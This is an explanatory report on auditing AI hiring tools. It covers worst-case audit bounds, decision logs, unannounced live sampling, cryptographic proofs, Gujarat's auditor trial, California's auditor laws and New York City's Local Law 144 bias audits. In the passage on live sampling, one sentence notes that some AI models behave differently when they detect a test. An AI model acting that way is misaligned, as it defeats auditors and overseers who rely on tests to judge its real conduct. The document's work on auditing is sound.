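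Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate what the auditor can conclude without that assumption. They suppose that the system in use must agree with the audited system on the cases the auditor checked and may differ on all others. They prove that, however the auditor chooses the cases, the gap between the groups could still grow by at least:

(N − B) ÷ s_max

Here *B* is the number of cases checked, s_max is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if they changed. In the example, *N* is 950, made up of the 500 rejected men, who could pass instead, and the 450 women who passed, who could be rejected. Checking 200 cases fixes at most 200 of these decisions and leaves at least 750 open, so the gap could grow by (950 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 75 points, from the original 5 to 80. Because the groups are equal in size, the bound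 is exact. A system could therefore pass an audit of 200 known cases and still have a gap of 80 points in use, if nothing else ties the audited system to the one in use.

The gap is limited to 80 points only if the auditor used every check on a decision that could widen it. Such a sample would contain only rejected men and successful women, so it would be useless for estimating the gap. A sample of 100 men and 100 women that reproduces the true 5-point gap fixes only 95 of the 950 decisions that could widen it, so the gap could still be about 90 points.

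These figures, including the 80-point one, describe the worst case and don't predict what vendors do. In the worst case, the system can give any decision to any individual outside the test set, without following a pattern, and the auditor never examines the system in use. Real models have to follow patterns to some extent. When Verma and colleagues calculated the largest possible changes for ordinary logistic regression models and neural networks, using data on students, borrowers and criminal defendants, the results were always below the bound.

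The calculation helps more with deciding how to spend an audit budget. Doubling the number of known cases to 400 reduces the worst-case gap only from 80 points to 60, and the auditor would have to check all 950 critical decisions to rule out any increase. Evidence that the live system is the audited one is much more useful, because it makes the 14-point margin valid again.

### Records, live samples and proofs

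A record of which version made each decision is probably the easiest such evidence to provide. Facchini proposes that every response from a provider's model should identify the model's version, and that any change should trigger a new audit. An auditor could then see that the report covers one version and that another handled the June applications. But a version label is the provider's own statement, and it doesn't cover the employer's prompt or cut-off. It can show that an audit may be out of date, but not whether the tool has become more or less fair.

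Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend a decision log that records the version in use, the settings and thresholds, and any manual override for each decision, along with the dates of vendor updates. The auditor can then calculate impact ratios separately for each version and cut-off. Keeping logs for the six months that the EU AI Act requires would not cover a full year of applications. Even with all these fields, the log can't show whether it includes every applicant or whether somebody has altered it.

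Auditors can avoid the problem of known test cases by sampling live decisions unannounced. The auditor waits until the system has processed real applications, then picks some at random and obtains the records. Since nobody knew in advance which ones the auditor would choose, the sample represents all the decisions on the list. Sampling this way also helps because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Sampling 100 men and 100 women every month would narrow the margin of error for the year to about 4 points, if the underlying rates were the same as in the example. A yearly average can still hide a bad month, and the result applies only to decisions already made.

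Live sampling also requires a complete list to draw from, and the auditor can check completeness only against a second source of data that the auditee doesn't control. If a job board forwarded 2,400 applications and the employer's log contains 2,000, the auditor can ask about the missing 400. The auditor could also contact applicants directly. If 60 randomly chosen applicants supply their decision letters and all 60 match the log, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the entries are missing or wrong. That conclusion is weaker if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In Amsterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that the totals it received largely agreed with the city's internal reports, but both sets of figures came from the city.

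Cryptography offers a way to tie a decision to a particular model without revealing the model. It works in three steps:

1. The vendor publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the vendor cannot later match it to a different one.
2. The auditor asks for a result, such as the gap between two groups on a set of applications. The vendor returns the result with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which anyone can check, that the committed model produced it.
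3. When the tool is in use, each score comes with a similar proof that the committed model calculated it from that applicant's data.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the vendor also commits to its training data and proves that the model was trained on it. Auditors can later request other calculations on the data or the model.

Proofs of simple statistics are already practical. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved the demographic parity gap on 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, using 32 proofs that each took less than four seconds to produce. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. The design selects the applications at random so that a bank cannot choose favourable ones.

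Proving that a model treats similar individuals alike is much harder. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that one method, FairProof, takes exponentially longer as a neural network grows, which rules out large models.

A valid proof can also rest on bad data. During the mortgage test, the software read a placeholder code as an actual value, which distorted the fairness figure. The researchers had to publish rules for cleaning the data before they could rely on the result. A proof of the uncorrected calculation would have certified the wrong figure. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a result proved on a fixed, known test set may not hold for new cases, so a proof about one set of applicants does not establish how the model treats others.

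For a résumé tool, proofs would be most useful where a vendor refuses to let an auditor see its model, or gives the auditor only yes-or-no answers, leaving little chance of spotting false ones. A proof can show that the right model scored an applicant, but most employers would get more from a complete log and unannounced samples, because these also cover the parser, the cut-off and the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview.

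## Who audits, by what standard, and what follows from a finding

An auditor who finds that the résumé tool passes women at 0.6 times the men's rate has to report this to the employer that hired the auditor. If the employer dislikes the finding, it can hire a different auditor next year. The sixth premise, that the auditor is able and willing to report what they found, is therefore harder to rely on when the audited organization chooses and pays the auditor. The seventh premise, that a bad finding leads to correction, depends on what regulators, courts and customers do with the report.

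An employer can put pressure on auditors without bribing them, by asking several firms how they would handle applicants whose sex is unknown and hiring the one with the most convenient answer. Firms then gain from a reputation for leniency. If clients mainly want a clean report, the cheapest firm gets the work, and the cheapest way to produce a clean report is to skip most of the testing.

### A trial of independent auditors in Gujarat

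The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement.

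The state already had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

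The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the auditor's readings again, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

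The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

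Auditors hired by the plants reported 7 per cent of particle readings as over the limit, while the engineers reported 59 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement was therefore not simply the result of one group having more honest firms.

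Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties on modest violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The average effect also depends on a few very high readings. Capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

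Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported readings rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests it had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. The changes probably also depend on each other. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor $10,000 in repeat business, and a regulator rechecks one audit in five. The penalty for being caught must then exceed $50,000 (10,000 ÷ 0.2) to make leniency unprofitable. If the client has no say in who audits it next year, leniency no longer earns that repeat business, and a much smaller penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe.

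Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation, adds that the regulator also set the auditors' fee in advance. Duflo and colleagues warned that engineers and auditors might start to collude in time, which could erode the benefits.

### How far the result carries over to AI

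Auditors have the same incentive to please a client in any industry, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the auditee hired the auditor. The trial is therefore strong evidence that certificates and the threat of removal may not be enough. It is much weaker evidence of how large the improvement would be for AI, for three reasons.

AI bias audits are harder to recheck. The engineers could take their own sample from the same chimney, but someone rechecking a bias audit usually has to start from the auditee's application log and would repeat any omission in it. AI auditors also have more room for judgement. They may pool jobs, exclude small groups or choose test data, and each choice can be defensible. A second auditor who makes the same choices will get the same flattering ratio, so for the recheck to be useful, they have to make those choices afresh.

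Penalties under AI laws are also weaker. The plants cleaned up where the regulator was likely to punish them. Most AI laws set no limit that a tool can violate, so an employer that accurately reports a ratio of 0.6 may face no penalty.

Finally, assignment requires a supply of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all following standard procedures. Learning how a complex AI system works takes a lot of effort, which would be wasted if the auditor changed every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. A regulator could, for example, assign an auditor for three years without renewal. Assignment seems worth trying first for hiring tools, where the calculation is simple and many firms could do it. There is some precedent, since courts already choose or approve outside monitors in some discrimination cases.

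### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 regulates who may perform certain audits, and SB 813 creates a special status for auditors with proven expertise. Neither law changes who chooses or pays the auditor.

AB 1405 requires a state agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, and a short description of its services and of the procedures and standards it uses, but the law does not require an examination.

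The independence rules prohibit several kinds of relationship:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran for the auditee.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.
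- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the auditee for the matter under audit.

The enacted text sets no waiting period before an auditor can take a job with the auditee, though an earlier draft would have barred such jobs for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them. The agency can investigate reports of misconduct by other auditors, remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem, and refer cases to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations to the authorities.

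The enacted text of SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for the status of "independent verification organization" and how they can lose it. The status recognises an auditor's expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing suitable measures. The law gives these organisations no power to certify that a system is safe, fair or lawful, and the agency must state that publishing its criteria does not endorse any system. These organisations must be paid at market rates, and their payment cannot depend on the result. An earlier draft ruled out any financial dependence on the company under assessment, while the final version rules out only operational and management dependence.

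SB 813 also states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that several bills had proposed independent audits of AI but that California had enacted none of those requirements. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". That description is fair, because a register and a record of misconduct would be useful if the state later made audits compulsory.

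The main weakness is that the rules resemble Gujarat's old safeguards. They ban side interests and payment by result, but a company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The auditor must give the auditee a report that suggests, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency, but AB 1405 does not require the auditee to publish the report or follow its advice. By contrast, the committee describes a proposal from the AI company Anthropic that would require developers of advanced models to engage an outside evaluator, who would publish a review and be largely free to criticise the developer in it.

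### Certifying a management system and testing a product

An independent auditor can still report only on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. To certify the résumé tool's developer, an auditor would check that it assesses risks and effects on people, assigns someone to deal with them, audits itself and corrects problems.

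The standard sets no minimum impact ratio. A developer could identify a risk of bias against women, have a manager formally accept the risk that remained after some mitigation, and keep its certificate while the tool passed women at 0.6 times the men's rate. In a *product test*, an auditor would run the tool or analyse its past decisions, and would report that ratio. But a product test covers one version on one date, whereas a good management system should require the developer to test each new version. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, but only the product test supports a claim about how the tool treats applicants.

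ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their knowledge of AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers. That standard bars them from certifying a management system they have advised on in the past two years, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The general standard also forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product, because buyers might think the certifier had tested it.

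The EU is writing its own standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a developer that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, prEN 18286, on quality management, became the first draft to reach public consultation. Separate drafts cover bias and data quality. CEN and CENELEC then adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish the main standards by late 2026. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027, which gives the two bodies more time.

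ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. The wording of the European standards will matter a great deal because most developers of high-risk systems will assess themselves against them.

### Meeting a standard without achieving its purpose

DNA evidence is a good example of what loose wording allows. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, US laboratories often use software to calculate how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed than if they had not. The analyst first has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the mixture. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, requires each laboratory to test the software before using it in criminal cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample give reliable results.

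*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compares the standard with five test reports from four laboratories on one such program, STRmix. It concludes that all five reports could count as compliant, although each fell short of the standard's goals. Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. One report described false negative rates of up to 16 per cent as performance "as expected", but had not stated in advance what rate would be acceptable. None of the five reports used the software's errors to set limits on the kinds of sample it should analyse.

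The standard permits this because it does not define what it means for a laboratory to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate or perform "sufficient" studies. One laboratory used a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs gave consistent results. Even if every laboratory had to state its acceptable error rates in advance, and name the samples on which the software exceeded them, each could still choose its own rates.

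The study shows more clearly what the standard allows than how it affects laboratories' work. The researchers deliberately read each requirement in the most permissive way. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. Five reports are also a small sample, since at least 91 US laboratories use the program. Compliance still matters in court. One federal court treated a program's compliance with such standards as a reason to admit its results, while others have excluded results because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. If a laboratory never sets a range, the defence has less basis for challenging its results.

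The study uses the term *audit washing* for an audit that gives false assurance by lending credibility to an inadequate system. This is easy to confuse with three other failures:

| | Definition | Example with the résumé tool | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A false statement that its maker believes | The auditor swaps the columns for men and women | Recalculation by someone else |
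| Fraud | A statement its maker knows to be false, or a deliberate concealment, meant to mislead | The employer deletes rejected women from the log | Surprise checks and penalties |
| Symbolic compliance | Meeting a rule's wording in a way that does not serve its purpose | An oversight committee meets each year but never sees selection rates | More exact requirements |
| Audit washing | An audit leads people to trust a system that is inadequate in the respect they care about | The employer advertises an "independent audit" of its policies while the tool rejects qualified women | Publishing what the auditor tested and left out |

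Audit washing describes an audit's effect on its audience, so any of the other three can cause it. It requires an inadequate system but no lie or breach of a rule, and the employer may sincerely believe its own advertisement. The genotyping study is evidence of possible symbolic compliance. To show audit washing, it would also have to establish that STRmix is unreliable for samples that courts relied on because of the audits. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues concluded from readings clustered just below the limit that auditors had fabricated data, which is fraud. The distinction matters for lawmakers because tougher penalties for lying would not correct a committee that meets on schedule but looks at the wrong figures.

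### What happens after a bad result

Publicity can be enough to make companies fix a fault. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

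| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit improved greatly within about 15 months, although no law required them to. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that being named in the first audit made a difference, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may also have improved. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so some of the progress may have been specific to those photographs.

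Publicity had advantages here that it would often lack in hiring. Anyone could understand the error rates, the companies were well known, and they could improve the product with better training data. The customers for a résumé tool are employers, who may not realize that it has screened out good applicants, and applicants cannot choose another tool.

A regulator can issue a *correction order*, which does not depend on customers. Under the EU AI Act, a regulator that finds a risky system in breach of the law can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Orders work only if someone reads the audit reports. In 2005 a group of industrialists sued to end Gujarat's pollution audits, complaining that the regulator had never acted on them, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator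 to act on them. A corrected system also needs to be tested again, since Amsterdam's repaired welfare model went live with a different bias.

*Withdrawal* stops a system from doing further harm, but people then depend on whatever replaces it. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who had shown biases of their own. Withdrawal can also be partial. Courts that exclude DNA results outside the range in which the software was tested leave it available for other samples. An employer could likewise stop using a tool for warehouse jobs but keep it for office jobs where it has performed well.

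Unlike these measures, *liability* can compensate people whom the tool has already rejected, because it lets them claim damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to look for faults before anyone sues.

### Whether liability discourages candid audits

The usual objection to liability, which also applies to California's civil rights rules, is that testing can produce evidence against the company. The worry is greatest under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so a thorough audit gives it no defence.

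Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the résumé tool discriminates unlawfully, and successful claims would cost the employer $2 million. Without an audit, applicants are unlikely to discover the problem and have only a 10 per cent chance of winning, so the employer's expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × $2 million, or $60,000. If a candid audit reveals the fault, repairs cost $100,000 and the applicants' chance of winning rises to 50 per cent because they can obtain the report. The expected cost with an audit is therefore 0.3 × ($1 million + $100,000), or $330,000, plus the auditor's fee. An employer that considers only claims from past applicants has a financial reason to avoid the audit.

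The example leaves out future claims, which the repair would prevent, and it depends heavily on applicants' chances of winning without the audit. If those chances were 50 per cent, ignorance would cost the employer $300,000 and save it very little. The objection is therefore strongest, and audits are most needed, where victims cannot discover the harm themselves, as with most hiring tools.

One response is to reward companies for undergoing an audit. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made certification by an approved body a defence to claims of personal injury and property damage. A later draft replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Legislators were right to drop the stronger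 versions. If a clean certificate protects a company in court, the company will pay more for a lenient certifier, and injured people will bear the losses when the certifier is wrong.

US lending law offers a narrower protection. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results confidential, provided it takes appropriate corrective action if they show a likely violation. This encourages lenders to look for discrimination and correct it, but it also withholds evidence from borrowers they have already harmed.

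For hiring tools, a better compromise would be to require audits, so that employers cannot avoid learning about faults, and to reduce fines for employers that promptly report and fix them. Rejected applicants would keep their right to compensation and to see the report. Employers would still have a motive to seek a lenient auditor, which is another reason to have someone else appoint the auditor.

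## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion. Its operation is better documented than that of any other AI audit law, because researchers have collected the audits and interviewed the auditors, and state officials have checked the regulator's work.

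### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection held two rounds of public comment before adopting final rules in April 2023, and it began enforcing the law on 5 July.

Under the statute, reproduced with its rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool is covered if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

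- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors

The law covers the résumé tool if the employer rejects everyone below the cut-off without reading their résumés. If the employer instead gives the score and an interview 40 per cent of the weight each, and references 20 per cent, it needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Yet the software and its effect on applicants may be much the same. Under Colorado's 2026 rules, by contrast, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision unless the employer shows otherwise.

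The department's first draft, in September 2022, also covered tools that employers use to "modify" a conclusion. The final rules dropped that word but widened the definition in one respect, by no longer requiring the developer to have refined the model with separate training and testing data. They still exclude formulas in which people set all the weights by hand. The department's guidance also excludes software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, since those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

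In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) examined the 46 comments the department received in its last round of consultation. Vendors and hiring platforms mostly thought the law too broad, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, predicting that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that lobbying by vendors and large employers had weakened the definition. The phrase was already in the 2021 statute and the department added the narrow definition, although Groves and colleagues call the phrase itself a last-minute addition.

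### What the auditor calculates

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require ratios for age, disability or pregnancy. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

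If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares *scoring rates*, meaning the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the sample. The 2022 draft would have compared average scores instead. The choice matters a great deal. In the earlier bell-curve example, where scores average 60 for men and 57 for women, the results with equal numbers of men and women are:

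| Comparison | Men | Women | Women's figure ÷ men's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (2022 draft) | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |
| Share above the overall median of 58.5 (final rules) | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0.79 |
| Share above an employer's cut-off of 70 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

Comparing how often each group scores above the median is a clear improvement on comparing average scores. A ratio of averages can hide a large disparity, and it changes if the vendor adds 100 points to every score. But the median-based ratio matches what happens to applicants only if the employer passes the top half. An employer that interviews the top tenth could publish a ratio well above the one its applicants experience.

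The formula can also make the group that a tool favours look disadvantaged. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of software that flags possible plagiarism in coding tests, where being "selected" is bad for the applicant. If such a tool flags 10 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men, men get the lower ratio, 0.50, even though the tool treats them better.

An auditor may omit the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size, its selection or scoring rate and the reason for the exclusion. The threshold is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough. In the department's worked example, which has 168 applicants, a group of four people needs a ratio. In an audit of 10 million applications, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of almost 200,000.

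The law sets no pass mark for audits. The worked example includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women without any suggestion that the employer should respond. Guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws may. The penalties are for using a tool without an audit, failing to publish the summary or failing to give notice. They run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

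### Searching for the audits

The city keeps no central register of audits, so anyone who wants to read one has to find it on an employer's website. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how well this works with 155 students at Cornell University acting as job seekers. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

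| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. It would be easy to conclude that some 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, but the evidence doesn't support this. An employer may have published nothing for any of seven reasons:

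1. It doesn't use such a tool.
2. It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor.
5. It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk.
6. It sends notices to applicants by email or post.
7. It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer in the first group is acting legally, and one in the fifth is breaking the law if its tool is covered. The third group could include both kinds of employer. In each case, an outsider finds no audit on the employer's website and can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Nobody can calculate a violation rate, because the number of employers that needed an audit is unknown.

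Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The sample is tilted towards professional jobs, and the students did not apply for any, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They also searched within five months of the start of enforcement. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the finding that an outsider can't tell what a missing audit report or notice means.

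Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the researchers found were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

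Selective publication could easily produce such a gap. Suppose half of 100 audited tools fail the four-fifths rule, and employers publish nine in ten of the passing results but only one in ten of the failing ones. The public then sees 45 passes and five failures, an apparent failure rate of 10 per cent. Employers have a motive to withhold failing results because they can help an applicant sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, but if the chance of being caught is one in a hundred, the expected cost is about $5,500.

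### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for audits. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

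Much of the difference between this result and the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 comes from what each study counted. A full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations). If 2.3 per cent of all ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one. Many low ratios may also be due to chance, since some groups are very small. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected or scored a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

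Missing group data make even the better results hard to trust. In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and sometimes these applicants outnumbered the rest. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this share fell to 28 per cent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

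An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The pooled data doesn't have to come from similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found "silent duplicates", identical results in different employers' reports. Audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying analyses. This may be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how many of the people in JetBlue's audit applied to JetBlue.

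Audits that use test data don't examine an employer's real decisions. About 16 per cent of reports used test data, 75 per cent used records of real applicants, and the source was unclear in the rest. One audit with test data showed exactly the same selection rate for every group. The department's guidance directs employers that don't collect data on applicants' race and sex towards test data, so an employer can avoid scrutiny of its real decisions by not asking for that information.

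Many audits also lacked basic information or contained errors:

- In 86 per cent, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires it to publish.
- In 62 per cent, they could not identify the job.
- In 54 per cent, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the highest rate is the denominator. Most of these came from one auditor's way of combining data.
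- Some selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

Employers and vendors nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. The audit firm BABL AI said tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. Its standards may be lenient, or its clients may keep bad audits private.

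### How auditors obtained their data

Most of the interviews by Groves and colleagues describe problems that the published reports can't show. Between July 2023 and January 2024, they spoke to 17 experts and practitioners, one of whom did not allow quotation. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, and many of the participants sell audits, so they have an interest in stricter requirements. Their accounts are still valuable because several describe weaknesses in their own profession's work.

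The main practical obstacle was getting data from vendors, who often hold it. The law places duties only on the employer, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Some auditors found that confidentiality agreements between vendor and employer blocked access to the data. One described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the records.

Auditors who did get data had wide freedom in how they used it. One said that, in bad faith, they could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city bans inferred group data, but interviewees reported that auditors often guessed race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is. If the client assigned sex at random to get that split, the selection rates for men and women would be roughly equal however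 biased the tool was.

Some employers had another department in their company conduct the audit and considered this independent. But the city's rules bar anyone who works for the employer from serving as the auditor. The city does not approve auditors in advance, so it would learn of such a case only by checking.

The audit firm Eticas describes the same dependence from an auditor's side in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). While building software to automate these audits, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino noticed that the demographic makeup of the data in some published audits did not resemble New York's population. This may be lawful, because the city doesn't require local data or limit how old the data can be. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

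They also acknowledge that auditors rely on the data clients provide. They consider their own clients committed to compliance, but want regulators to examine a small random share of audited systems in full. Regulators would run each system with the developer and auditor present to confirm that the data came from the real system. Eticas sells auditing software and would probably gain from stricter rules. But this proposal would subject auditors' own work to checks, and it resembles the surprise measurements that helped make Gujarat's pollution audits honest.

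### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors concluded that enforcement was ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. To find out why, the state auditors called 311, the city's public helpline, and tried to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, recount. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits, including the JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington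 ones.)

Even with a working helpline, some applicants would have trouble making a complaint. The department asks people to include the name and type of the tool, but applicants who received no notice, and so have the strongest grounds for complaint, may not know that a tool was used.

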